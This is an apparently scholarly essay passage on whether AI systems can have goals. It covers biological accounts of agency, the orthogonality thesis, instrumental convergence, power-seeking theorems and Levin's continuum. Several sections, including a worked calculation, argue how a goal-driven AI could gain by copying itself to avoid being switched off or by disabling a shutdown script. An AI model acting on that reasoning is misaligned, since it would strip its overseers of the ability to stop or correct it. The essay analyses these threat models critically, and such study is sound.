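Hossaini's proposed safeguards follow from his definition of life. He wants standards that stop autonomous machines from drawing energy directly from their surroundings, energy audits of digital networks to detect emerging agents, and containment plans like those for epidemics. The energy rule would apply to a robot lawnmower with a solar panel, but not to a program running without permission in someone else's data centre. One of his examples also suggests that he has drawn the line in the wrong place. He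 lists smallpox alongside zebra mussels, but smallpox is a virus, and he doesn't count viruses as living because they do nothing outside the cells they infect. Smallpox killed hundreds of millions of people without being an agent in his sense.

### Goals that work against survival

If goals come from the need to stay alive, then goals that get an organism killed need an explanation. A honeybee that stings a person usually dies. Jaeger says in a footnote that in most cases organisms sacrifice themselves for their offspring, their relatives or other members of their species, and that inclusive fitness explains why.

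Inclusive fitness counts an animal's effect on its relatives' reproduction as well as its own. The biologist W. D. Hamilton put the idea into a rule, by which natural selection favours a costly act when

*r* × *b* > *c*

Here *c* is the number of offspring the animal gives up, *b* is the number its relative gains, and *r* is how closely the two are related. For full siblings *r* is 1/2, so a tendency that leaves an animal with two fewer offspring can still spread if it gives a sibling more than four extra.

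This is a good explanation of the bee, but it creates a problem for Jaeger. The sting protects relatives that carry many of the same genes, rather than keeping the bee's own chemistry going, and the bee has the tendency to sting because natural selection kept it. Selection acts from outside the individual bee, preserving some behaviours and discarding others, which is roughly what training does to a network. If defending the hive is still the bee's own goal, then the fact that a goal came from training doesn't by itself prevent it from being the network's own.

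Jaeger could reply that the bee's family line maintains itself through the bee, since he says that living systems must pass their organisation on to offspring if they are to evolve. But that doesn't explain a hunger striker who starves for a cause that will benefit none of her relatives. Jaeger treats suicide as a curious exception and remarks on how much effort it takes to overcome the survival instinct. The instinct is strong, but its strength doesn't explain where the goal that overcomes it comes from. Contraception is a more ordinary example because, as a reader of *meh bots* observed, it lets people satisfy an impulse while defeating the evolutionary reason they have it.

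A more modest version of the argument handles these cases better. Perhaps only something that must keep itself alive can have goals, but it can then adopt goals that have nothing to do with survival. This fits human beings well. However, it no longer explains each goal by a need, so its defenders have to show that goals couldn't arise in any other way. They can point out that until recently everything that plausibly had goals was alive, but we would expect that on a planet without advanced computers, whether or not goals require life.

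A bacterium's autonomy is also rather limited. According to *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024), a single-celled organism regulates itself, but its reactions to things like light seem to depend entirely on what kind of organism it is, not on what the individual has experienced or learned. So self-maintenance alone doesn't provide the more advanced kinds of autonomy, such as self-governance, that people often have in mind when they ask whether a machine's goals are its own.

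### Could a machine maintain itself?

Readers of *meh bots* also argued about the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger when its battery runs low. One thought this was exactly analogous to hunger. Another replied that a Roomba is a clever arrangement of switches and wants to recharge only in the sense that a lamp wants to shine. Autopoiesis offers a clearer way to compare a Roomba with a hungry animal. A Roomba with a flat battery sits undamaged until someone charges it, like the idle computer compared earlier with a mouse.

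Jaeger makes the same point about software, which people can store, erase and reload as often as they like. But being able to pause something doesn't show that it has nothing at stake while it is running, because some living things can pause too. Bacterial spores survive for years with almost no chemical activity, and clinics freeze human embryos.

Suppose a program had to earn the money for its own servers, and the hosting company would permanently delete it if its account ran out. It would have to act to continue existing, although it wouldn't make its own parts. Jaeger would exclude it because he thinks a program would have to generate its own hardware to its own specifications. He says engineers lack a computing architecture that gives rise to intrinsic goals, a way of computing that doesn't separate software from hardware, and the much more flexible materials this would require. He accepts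 that programs can imitate autopoiesis, and researchers have long produced self-reproducing patterns on grids of simple cells. But he thinks it extremely unlikely that such a simulation would be alive, partly because of mathematical arguments that it would always leave something out.

These are reasons to think a self-maintaining machine is far off, but they don't prove it impossible. Jaeger predicts that if anyone ever creates artificial general intelligence, it will come from a biological laboratory. His claim that algorithms will always remain tools is harder to refute, partly because he defines an algorithm as an automatic procedure that requires no agency. Someone who built a machine with goals could agree with him and say the machine was more than an algorithm.

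López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, work in the same biological tradition but draw a less rigid line. They agree that an organism's purposes come from within and a hammer's from its user. But they call this "one diagnostic dimension among several", and deny that it is enough to separate every organism from every possible machine. They propose four conditions that researchers can investigate separately:

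- autonomy, in which a system regenerates the structures that keep it going
- goal-directedness, in which it acts to stay viable
- agency, in which it anticipates possible futures and adjusts its dealings with its surroundings
- open-endedness, in which it can change what counts as staying viable

They intend the scheme to apply to artificial systems too. They also criticise earlier theorists, including Maturana and Varela, for treating agency as something that comes automatically with life, since this doesn't explain how agency could emerge gradually from simpler matter.

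In *Biological agency*, DiFrisco and Gawne (2025) reject the underlying idea that natural selection and physiology can't explain agency. They argue that it is unsound and that nothing suggests it will help experimental research. In their view, complex feedback mechanisms that evolved by natural selection explain the same behaviour better. They are writing about biology, not AI, but their criticism weakens the contrast between organisms and machines that Jaeger needs. If feedback explains why a bacterium swims towards sugar, then either the bacterium and some machines have goals in the same functional sense, or none of them do. Biologists have not settled the matter, as Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different* (2026) shows. Michael Levin reads much the same biology as evidence that organisms and machines differ by degree.

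### Goals that don't depend on being alive

If Jaeger is right about bacteria and today's computers, present AI systems have no goal of maintaining themselves. But he allows that algorithms can have purposes and can select from a range of tasks without direct human intervention, which is enough for them to choose subgoals. His argument also doesn't rule out learned goals, unless we accept that any goal that comes from outside the system belongs to someone else.

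AI researchers usually mean something looser by agency. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) discusses a functional definition of an agent as, roughly, a system that would change its policy if it knew that its actions affected the world differently. The thermostat wired to an air conditioner fails this test, because it keeps cooling a cold room. A coding agent may pass, because if it edits a file and finds that the shop's website loads a different one, it can switch to that file. Neither machine is alive, so being alive can't explain the difference between them.

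Even a machine with no need to survive may have a reason to avoid being switched off, as Bostrom's pi-computing machine does. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made an early version of this argument. Boden objected that he assumed machines could care about their goals, but the argument requires only a machine that reliably chooses actions that serve its goal and can work out that being switched off would interfere with it.

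Jaeger calls algorithms tools, like a hammer but more complex. If he means that they have no stake in their own existence, he is probably right about the ones in use today. But unlike a hammer, a coding agent is left to make most of the choices about how to do its task.

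## The argument that a general problem-solver is not an appliance

To toast bread over a fire, a person holds it near the flames, watches the colour and pulls it away in time. A toaster uses a timer and a slot at a fixed distance from a steady heat source. Grace (2020), in *Automated intelligence is not AI*, a post for the research group AI Impacts, uses this example to argue that a machine can replace human thought without thinking. Someone used intelligence to find the right distance and time, which were then built into the toaster's shape and timer.

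Grace gives several more examples. A person cleaning an oven looks at each kind of dirt and plans how to remove it, while a self-cleaning oven just gets very hot. Someone carving a chocolate rabbit has to know what rabbits look like, but someone using a mould doesn't. A juice dispenser doesn't need to recognise a glass if only a glass in the right place can press its button.

She explains the choice between the two methods by the effort each takes. Flexible intelligence is useful for many things, so people usually have some available when a new problem comes up. If the same problem keeps coming up, designing a device to solve it becomes worth the one-time effort.

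AI can do either kind of work, but a coding agent is useful mainly for its flexibility. Nobody worked out the repair for a particular shop's tax bug beforehand, so the agent has to find it. People who reject the toaster analogy think this difference matters more than whether the machine is alive. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Hard tasks that nobody has solved in advance require a system to plan, persist and choose subgoals.
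2. A system that can take on almost any goal could also pursue a goal its users wouldn't have chosen.
3. Intelligence doesn't determine a system's final goal.
4. Many different final goals make the same instrumental goals useful, such as staying in operation.
5. So a capable general-purpose system may resist being switched off, or take resources, although nobody told it to and it feels nothing.

### Persistence and planning

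Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect superintelligent AI to kill everyone if companies build it with anything like present methods. They defend the claim about hard tasks in *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They admit that an AI might cure Alzheimer's disease without persisting after setbacks, working out what it needs to know or running its own experiments, because the cure could turn out to be a simple drug. They think a cure for cancer is more likely to need a more driven system, though they aren't sure. Curing ageing, they think, would require an AI dogged and strategic enough to gain an extremely deep understanding of biochemistry.

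They think companies that train AI to solve harder problems will make it more driven, whether they mean to or not. The drive doesn't have to involve feeling or match the training target exactly. For example, natural selection favoured people who left descendants, but it gave them a separate desire for hot meals, which helped them have children.

The medical examples are thought experiments, and a system can persist at a task without having any goal beyond it. A coding agent that tries five repairs before one works is persistent, but it is still working towards the user's goal. Yudkowsky and Soares explain why training might produce a drive aimed at something else, but researchers still have to look for such a drive in actual systems.

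*Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments for catastrophic risk by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), discusses another reason to expect capable systems to have goals. Suppose a system prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea. A trader could keep offering it the drink it prefers to the one it has, charging a penny for each swap, until it had no money left. According to "coherence arguments", a capable system would avoid such traps, and to do so it must act as if it were maximising a single score, its expected utility. Such a system has a goal in a fairly strong sense. Bales, in other work, and the philosopher Elliott Thornley have disputed these arguments, partly because a system may be able to avoid the traps without maximising anything.

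### A system that takes any goal

A toaster's construction determines what it is for. Some writers call a system "goal-complete" if it can instead take any goal as input and effectively steer events towards it. They model the term on Turing-completeness, a computer's ability to run any program given enough time and memory. The 1976 arcade game Breakout ran on circuits that could play only Breakout. Today even an electric toothbrush may contain a general-purpose chip, which the manufacturer loads with the right program. By this analogy, AI is moving from systems that each do one job to systems that take the job as an instruction.

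The definition is too demanding if taken literally, because most conceivable goals are arbitrary arrangements of atoms, and averaged over all of them no method does better than acting at random. Mathematicians call such results "no free lunch" theorems. The definition makes sense only for goals that people might care about, and a system can cover more or fewer of those.

A product can contain a general-purpose part without being general-purpose itself. A toaster with a chip that could run a chess program still only makes toast, because the manufacturer loaded one program and connected the chip to a heating element. Engineers often restrict machines this way because simple machines are easier to test.

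Goal-completeness strengthens the argument a little. A toaster is safe partly because it can't do much, and a system that can pursue nearly any goal lacks that protection. But being able to pursue a bad goal doesn't mean the system will acquire one.

### Intelligence and final goals

Bostrom defends the orthogonality thesis by defining intelligence much as Pinker does, as skill at finding means to ends. He imagines an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, and he thinks it would be easier to build than one with human values. He also borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. This may be irrational, but the man could still be very good at scheduling his operations for Tuesdays.

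Armstrong thinks that the thesis, "taken literally, is false", so he defends a narrower version in *General Purpose Intelligence*. An agent that wanted to be much less efficient wouldn't stay intelligent for long, and one that needed twenty years to check what its goal was could hardly function. He excludes such goals and argues that highly intelligent agents could exist with more or less any other goal.

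Armstrong argues that anyone who denies the thesis has to name a goal that no efficient system could have. It would follow that a whole society with a million years, vast resources and every incentive could not build a machine that pursued that goal well, which is hard to believe of a goal like counting sand. He also points to the range of goals that people have had, from those of firefighters to those of serial killers.

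The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon accept that the thesis may be true of skill at finding means to a goal. But they argue that an AI would need a richer kind of intelligence to threaten humanity, including the ability to reflect on its goals, and that a system with this ability would seek ethical coherence. Bales and colleagues reply that many people in history could reflect on their goals and still threatened large parts of humanity. These examples show that an agent can have this ability and still be a threat, but not how common that would be among machines.

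The thesis is also only about what is possible, and Armstrong says that designers should take it mainly as a warning. A real development team aims for a small subset of the possible goals and may succeed. The thesis doesn't establish how likely the team is to fail.

### The off switch in numbers

In 2008 Omohundro described several "basic drives" of advanced AI, which he defined as tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom's similar list includes self-preservation, keeping its current goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources.

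Simple arithmetic shows why staying in existence is on the list. Suppose a system completes a task 90% of the time if it keeps running, but there is a 30% chance that someone will switch it off before it finishes. If it leaves the switch alone, its chance of success is

0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63

or 63%. Suppose it could avoid the switch by copying itself to another computer, and the time this took would cost it 5 percentage points. Its chance of success would then be 85%. A system that chooses whatever makes success most likely will avoid the switch, and would do so at any cost below 27 points, the difference between 90 and 63.

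The calculation is the same for any task, whether a robot is making toast or a program is proving theorems, and a fear of death wouldn't change it. An ordinary toaster is also less likely to finish its toast if someone may unplug it, but it doesn't compare options, so it does nothing to prevent that.

Changing the assumptions can reverse the result:

| | Score if it leaves the switch alone | Score if it avoids the switch |
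|---|---|---|
| Long task, and stopping counts as failure | 63 | 85 |
| Task that takes one step | 90 | 85 |
| Stopping counts as much as carrying on | 90 | 85 |
| Goal is to do the task unless told to stop | 93 | 59.5 |

In a one-step task, the system finishes before anyone can reach the switch, so giving up 5 points would gain it nothing. Bostrom allows for this by applying his argument only to goals that extend some way into the future.

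Designers could also make the system indifferent to being switched off by giving it the same credit for stopping, 0.9, that it would expect from carrying on. Its score is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.9. The credit has to be about right, because below roughly 0.73 the system once again does better by avoiding the switch, and above 0.9 it has a reason to get itself switched off.

If the goal is to do the task unless told to stop, stopping when told counts as success, and the score is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.93. A system that escaped the switch would fail whenever the order came, so its score would be 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595. However, stopping on request is more certain to succeed than attempting the task, so this system too might try to provoke the order.

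All of these remedies are easy to write into a sum but harder to build into a trained network, because nobody types in its goals. The sum also doesn't determine how a system would avoid the switch. The system would ask the user to wait an hour if that worked just as well and lowered its score by only one point.

### Drexler's services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, accepts that AI may eventually do nearly everything people can do, but denies that a single agent has to do it. He describes a large collection of services, each with its own task, such as translating, designing machinery, checking designs, asking customers what they want or developing new services. The collection as a whole is generally intelligent, much as an economy can produce almost anything although no single firm can. Agents are one kind of product the collection could supply.

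Drexler uses the orthogonality thesis as an argument against instrumental convergence. If any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal, a very intelligent system can have a small goal that it can soon complete. Google's translation system has no goal beyond translating the current sentence, and a more intelligent version would just translate better. Planning to gain resources would waste computing time, so developers who optimise the system for its job have a reason to remove such planning.

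He knows that a narrow goal can sometimes justify a huge subgoal. Around 1990 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky told him that a machine trying to play the best possible chess might turn everything within reach into chess-playing hardware. But most customers want a good translation by Friday, not the best possible one however many resources it takes.

In Drexler's model, services still show some of the tendencies on Bostrom's list, but for more ordinary reasons. Self-driving cars avoid crashes, companies protect useful software from tampering, and competition improves technology. Drexler calls these tendencies tropisms, a word for the way plants grow towards light. He thinks treating them as the will of a superintelligence is like attributing a will to the economy.

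Drexler shows that broad abilities don't require one agent with far-reaching goals. His model has done less well as a forecast, because he argued in 2019 that general-purpose agents "offer no compelling value", and AI companies now sell them. Bales and colleagues report the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's explanation that systems with goals are well suited to complex tasks in the real world. Drexler also warned that AI services could help people build dangerous agents.

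A bounded task isn't necessarily short, either. Suppose there is a 2% chance in any hour that someone will stop a system. A translation that takes one second then has about a six in a million chance of being interrupted, which is too small to be worth avoiding. For a job that takes sixteen hours, the chance is about 28%, close to the figure in the worked example. Even though that job has an end, an agent that cared only about finishing it would have something to gain by avoiding interruption.

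### What the power-seeking theorems show

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow distinguishes what would be useful to have from what is worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help him achieve his aims, but he doesn't try to become a billionaire because it would take too much time and he would probably fail. Similarly, an AI whose only goal was to fetch a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to develop new technology first.

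He then works out what an ideally rational agent would choose if its desires were a random sample of all possible desires. The agent is equally likely to choose either of any two options. With more options, or a series of choices, he finds that it leans towards actions with more predictable results, keeping its present desires, and choices that lead to more choices later. For example, suppose an agent can take one of five different prizes, offered on successive days. With random desires, it will like the first prize best only one time in five, so it will wait on the first day four times in five.

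A bias towards more choices can lead an agent to risk its survival. Gallow describes a game in which an agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Because playing can lead to more choices, the agent will tend to play. He also stresses that one outcome can be more likely than another without being likely. People asked to pick a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either. He concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis is "mostly false" but contains some truth.

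This doesn't contradict the off-switch calculation, which was for a system that cared only about completing its task. Gallow's random agent might care about anything, and might even want to be switched off for its own sake. Bales and colleagues object that an actual AI's desires won't be a random sample, because developers train it for particular purposes. The same objection applies to any prediction of what AI will want that relies on counting possible goals.

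Alexander Turner and colleagues published a well-known argument of that kind in 2021. They define power, roughly, as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and prove that for most ways of assigning rewards to possible states, it is better to keep options open. In a simplified case, an agent can enter either a shutdown state, which it can never leave, or a room with three places where it could settle. If we randomly assign four different rewards to these four states, shutdown gets the highest reward a quarter of the time, so a patient agent will avoid it in the other three quarters.

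Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, responds by replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large set of states that an agent can move between but never leave. In each one, the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has thirty states and the room has three places, the highest reward falls in Dreamland about 91% of the time. By the same reasoning as before, most agents will go there and stay. A defender could reply that a sensible agent would see that thirty ways to count sheep are no better than one. But then we can't predict what agents will want by counting states, which is how the argument concluded that they will avoid shutdown.

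Thorstad also notes that an agent acts on its actual values, so we can learn little about its behaviour from shuffled versions of those values. His earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), argues that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design AI. At most, they could show that designers should use some judgement.

Thorstad's main complaint is that people infer a very strong claim from a weak one. Power would help with many goals, but it doesn't follow that many agents will pursue it, let alone pursue it until they have permanently disempowered humanity. Money would help Thorstad, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. An AI might similarly have several goals that limit one another.

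To show that language models understand such restraints, he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer as fast as possible. The model refused on the grounds that this would cause unnecessary harm. The answer is good evidence that the model understands such restraints but weak evidence that they motivate it, since it had nothing to lose by refusing in a conversation.

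Other philosophers have questioned different parts of the theory. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that it needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. The worked example uses a simple account, in which an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds at least some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but thinks the claim may not predict much, because an agent's options can't always be ranked by how much power they give it.

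These objections weaken predictions of catastrophe much more than they weaken the claim that an agent may have a reason to avoid interruption. An agent that isn't trying to rule the world could still disable a program that keeps stopping its work, which is already a problem for the people who run such agents.

### Loosemore on what an AI "will" do

In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, a paper for a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, Loosemore (2014) objects to unqualified predictions about machines that don't exist. His main example is Omohundro's statement that an advanced AI "will resist being turned off", copy itself and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. Omohundro did, however, qualify this prediction with the words "without special precautions".

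Loosemore thinks these predictions assume one kind of design, in which the AI reasons logically from explicit goal statements and never doubts its conclusions. The nanny of his title is an AI that is told to maximise human pleasure and decides to put everyone on a dopamine drip. When its programmers protest that something has gone wrong, it has to answer that it doesn't care. But Loosemore argues that a machine this intelligent would know its reasoning can fail, and would contradict itself by ignoring that knowledge.

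He prefers systems in which many simple elements adjust to one another under many weak constraints, so that no single goal statement controls the whole system. In 2014 he wrote that no logical machine had general human-level intelligence, but that about seven billion people did, and he counted people as systems of the kind he prefers.

His point about design has held up. A language model is a network in which nobody can identify a goal statement, and it usually takes a lot of context into account, so predictions about a logical maximiser may not apply to it.

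The alleged contradiction is less convincing. A machine can doubt its beliefs about the world without doubting its goal. As in the reply to Pinker, learning what the programmers meant by "pleasure" wouldn't by itself make the nanny pursue it. The seven billion examples aren't very reassuring either, since people often resist being stopped. Loosemore also predicts that a badly designed logical AI would notice the flaw and redesign itself to be safe. Nobody has built such a machine, and his prediction is as confident as the ones he criticises.

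### How general does a system have to be?

The argument is strongest for subgoals that a machine chooses, such as staying in operation. This still differs from a bacterium's self-maintenance, because the machine would switch itself off if that served the task better. The argument also allows for learned goals of almost any kind, but only experiments can show which ones training produces. It gives no reason to expect felt desires, and little reason to expect a system to revise its final goal.

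Searching for a solution is different in kind from having one built in, as a toaster does, but many systems do both. A coding agent that has to rename a thousand files, for example, may write a short script to do it, which is rather like building a small appliance. Systems also differ by degree in how wide a range of problems they can solve, from chess positions alone to much of the work that people do on computers.

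But a gradual increase in the range of things a system can act on can make a sudden difference. A chess program may examine millions of positions, and a power cut would make it lose the game, but none of its moves can protect the power supply because the positions contain only pieces and squares. A coding agent works with files on a computer, and one of them may be the script that shuts it down. For the argument that a system has a reason to avoid being switched off to apply, the agent must be able to represent its own shutdown and have some action available that would prevent it, but it doesn't have to be able to do everything a person can.

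## The argument that machines and organisms lie on one spectrum

### Purpose as feedback

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project failed, but according to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of feedback. Wiener and Bigelow then wrote a short paper on the idea with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, which helped to found cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines.

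In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) consider only how an object and its surroundings affect each other, not the object's internal structure. They call behaviour purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed towards a goal. A clock doesn't meet this definition because, although somebody built it for a purpose, its hands aren't moving towards any final position. A torpedo that homes in on a ship does, because signals from the ship correct its course. Engineers call this negative feedback, in which the size of the error controls the correction.

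The same account fits a person lifting a glass of water. She decides to drink without choosing which muscles to contract, and her hand corrects its path on the way. A machine that corrects too strongly will overshoot, swing back too far and miss its target. Patients with damage to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, have a similar problem: the hand swings more and more widely as the glass approaches the mouth, until the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested that the cerebellum's main job is to control this kind of feedback. The example gives the comparison some support because it shows similarities in how machines and people fail, as well as in how they succeed.

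They also ranked purposeful behaviour by how much prediction it involves. An amoeba follows whatever attracts it without predicting where its target will go. A cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse will be. A person throwing a stone at a moving target has to predict the paths of both. Machines can appear at several levels of this ranking, so it already placed animals and machines on one scale. But the paper claims only that the two behave in the same broad ways. It reports "deep differences" in how they work inside, including the use of proteins in organisms and metal in machines.

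The philosopher Richard Taylor objected to nearly all of this. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), he pointed out that under the paper's definition of behaviour, a motionless object surrounded by moving ones is behaving. Rosenblueth and Wiener defended the approach in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, asking what important difference it would make to the analysis whether a car chasing a man down a road had a human driver or mechanical sense organs and controls.

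Some goals, however, are harder to explain by feedback. Suppose a woman searches a drawer for a key that she left at the office. She plainly has a goal, yet she gets no signals from the key and won't find it there. A defender can reasonably say that she still gets feedback by comparing what she sees with a memory of the key, but that explanation depends on something inside her, which the 1943 method set aside.

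### Levin's case for a continuum

Levin, in *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)*, an essay for the magazine Noema, goes much further. He is a biologist at Tufts University who treats cells and tissues as having goals and memories, and uses this idea to influence what they do. His case for a continuum goes roughly like this:

1. Every person began as a single egg cell, which looks like a subject for chemistry and physics. The egg develops gradually, and there is no step at which a purposeful mind suddenly appears.
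2. Evolution also produced minds gradually, over a much longer time.
3. Engineers can combine living tissue with electronics in many proportions. If a being is half human cells and half circuits, neither "organism" nor "machine" describes it well.
4. So we should expect a continuum, and anyone who claims there is a sharp line has to explain what creates it.

He doesn't think his opponents have explained this. They credit evolution with something special, but evolution works by trial and error, which engineers can use too. He also asks how they would judge a friendly, eloquent visitor from space who looked metallic and might have been created with the help of other minds. They could judge it by its abilities, what it is made of or where it came from, but he thinks they rarely say which.

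Much of the biological evidence concerns cells that reach a normal result in an abnormal way. Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, start from a definition of intelligence attributed to the psychologist William James: a fixed goal with variable means of achieving it. They give the example of a newt's kidney, where eight to ten cells normally join to form the wall of a tiny tube. If researchers give the cells extra copies of their genetic material, the cells grow larger and fewer of them make a tube of the same shape. When the cells are enormous, a single one bends round on itself and leaves a hole in the middle. In another experiment, tadpoles with eyes on their tails could learn from what they saw, although the eyes had no direct connection to the brain.

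These results are surprising, and it is natural to say that the cells are aiming for a tube. DiFrisco and Gawne's view that evolved feedback mechanisms explain such behaviour also fits the newt, so the results don't show how much, if anything, beyond feedback is involved. This isn't an objection to a cybernetic account of goals, in which a goal is just a state that a system steers towards.

### The cognitive light cone

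Levin borrowed the term "light cone" from physics, where it shows which events a flash of light can reach, and used it to compare minds. His *Why We Fear Diverse Intelligence Like AI* defines a system's cognitive light cone as the scale, in space and time, of the largest goal the system could pursue. He and Pezzulo describe the bacterium and the person in the table below, and the same definition extends to the thermostat and the dog.

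| | A large goal for it | Reach in space | Reach in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Keep the room at 20 degrees | One room | The present |
| Bacterium | Get to where there is more sugar | Around the size of a cell | Minutes |
| Dog | Return to a bone it buried | The neighbourhood | Perhaps days |
| Person | Stabilise world food prices | The planet | A century, beyond her own death |

The measure concerns goals, not effects. Bacteria put much of the oxygen into the Earth's atmosphere, but a bacterium doesn't have a planetary light cone, because no bacterium adjusts its behaviour to reach a particular oxygen level. A person trying to change food prices may have almost no effect on them and still have a very large cone.

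The table also shows that the cone is not quite a single measurement. A thermostat controls a much larger space than a bacterium, but few people would call it more sophisticated. Pezzulo and Levin say that a cone in space and time is only an approximation. A honeybee, for instance, may navigate long distances without looking far ahead in time. Pezzulo and Levin would add other dimensions, including how complex a system's goals are and how many ways it can achieve them.

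Levin also arranges systems by what he calls persuadability, or how best to change what they do. We have to alter a mechanical clock's parts, but we only need to change a thermostat's setting. We can train a dog and reason with a person. He says we can't work out a system's place on this spectrum by reasoning alone and have to test which methods work.

More than one method may work on the same system. An orthopaedic surgeon is right to treat the body as a mechanical device, but a psychotherapist who did the same would be useless. So he thinks words like "machine" and "mind" indicate which tools somebody plans to use on a thing, not what the thing really is. This seems close to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which people predict a system's behavior by treating it as having beliefs and desires.

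### What Levin says about present AI

Levin declines to place ChatGPT, or any other AI, on the spectrum between the bacterium and the person. He calls doing so "premature" because nobody has a good definition of true intelligence or of an inner perspective. He also calls current AIs "meager" and complains that the focus on language models distracts people from the wider range of possible minds. If he is right, nobody can confidently deny that software has goals, but he can't be cited as an authority for saying that it does.

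He is somewhat less reserved in the 2026 paper, where Pezzulo and Levin accept that some AI systems and robots meet the definition of intelligence as flexible problem-solving. But they say that people usually supply an AI system's training data, range of actions and rewards, whereas living things have to maintain themselves and pursue their own goals from the start. Jaeger could agree with nearly all of this. The disagreement is about whether this difference between organisms and machines is permanent or only applies to the machines people have built so far.

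The paper proposes that engineers learn from five features of living things:

- Organisms are autonomous from the beginning, whereas AI developers often treat autonomy as something to add later.
- Their bodies grow out of cells that are active themselves, while a robot's intelligence usually controls passive hardware.
- Organisms keep rebuilding themselves without losing their abilities. Most current learning systems struggle with changing demands, and may forget old skills when they learn new ones.
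- They make use of physical limits. An animal's shape and weight, for example, do some of the work of walking, as they do in certain robots.
- Signals between the parts allow a goal of the whole body to steer them. If biologists graft a salamander's tail onto its side, it slowly turns into a limb, although the cells at its tip have suffered no damage.

The first of these matters most for machine goals. Pezzulo and Levin suggest that autonomy could let AI generate and sustain its own goals, and their more ambitious target is a machine that maintains the conditions for its own existence. Such a machine would have a goal of self-maintenance, and Jaeger finds it reassuring that machines lack this kind of goal. Pezzulo and Levin mention that greater autonomy raises ethical questions, but their paper is mostly about how to make machines more capable. They also disclose that Levin's laboratory receives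 research funding from Astonishing Labs, a company that wants to work in biologically inspired AI. The funding doesn't make the argument wrong, but the company could benefit if engineers accept it.

They describe cancer as one way the biological design goes wrong. In their account, it begins when cells disconnect from the network that coordinates the body and return to the single-cell goals of surviving, moving and reproducing. Machines don't currently have this problem because their parts have very little autonomy, but engineers who followed the second design principle would give the parts more.

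### Brains as machines

A shorter argument doesn't need a gradual series. *Isn't there something special about humans that mere machines could never emulate?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, points out that brains are made of parts that people can study and come to understand. Much about brains remains unexplained, including how their hundreds of trillions of synapses, or connections between nerve cells, work together. But there is no reason to think the unexplained parts run on magic, so the brain is just an enormously complicated machine.

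If that is right, at least one machine has goals, so being a machine can't rule them out. This is a useful reply to anyone who thinks that goals need a non-physical ingredient. But it doesn't help much in deciding whether a particular machine can have goals, because one machine having them doesn't show that another can.

The argument also depends on what "machine" means. If a machine is anything with parts that obey the laws of physics, then brains, bacteria and toasters are all machines. Jaeger can accept this argument and keep his position, because he distinguishes between physical things that make themselves and physical things that don't.

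The danger that worries Yudkowsky and Soares depends only on whether machines become able to predict and steer events, so the page's argument doesn't rely on the comparison. The page says that an AI might do the same work as a brain in a different way, just as the chess computer Deep Blue found winning moves very differently from Garry Kasparov.

Levin's argument differs from this one, though the two may seem similar. He rejects the claim that living things are machines as firmly as he rejects the claim that they are not. He thinks both sides wrongly assume that an organism has one true description. He also denies that his view implies that minds are computers. He considers computation a useful description for some purposes, but thinks it misses a great deal about simple machines as well as people.

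### Gradual change and real differences

Day turns into night without a sharp boundary, but midnight is still dark. Similarly, an egg cell might develop gradually into an adult and still differ from that adult in almost every respect that matters. If the transition is smooth, we won't find the exact moment when goals appeared, but they may still have been absent at the start.

Levin accepts that the kinds of agent on his spectrum differ in real ways. He compares them to the chemical elements, which all belong in one periodic table although hydrogen and lead have little in common. So the continuum threatens Andreessen's position less than it first appears to. He could give up the sharp line between living things and everything else, and still say that present AI is so near the low end that the word "goal" is misleading. He would need evidence for that, as would anyone who placed AI higher.

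The embryo example is also limited because it starts with something already alive. A fertilised egg takes in nutrients and maintains itself, so by Jaeger's standard it has a goal of its own before it first divides. Embryology shows that brains and complicated purposes develop gradually out of simple living things, which he never disputed, but it doesn't show goals arising in something that isn't alive.

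The origin of life would be a better example than the embryo, since chemicals that weren't alive gave rise to cells that were. That change may also have been gradual, but nobody observed it. Pezzulo and Levin also cite research in which networks of chemicals showed simple forms of learning. This is more relevant than the embryo because a few interacting chemicals aren't a living cell, so if they can learn, learning doesn't require life. They might still lack goals, because a system can change with experience without steering towards anything.

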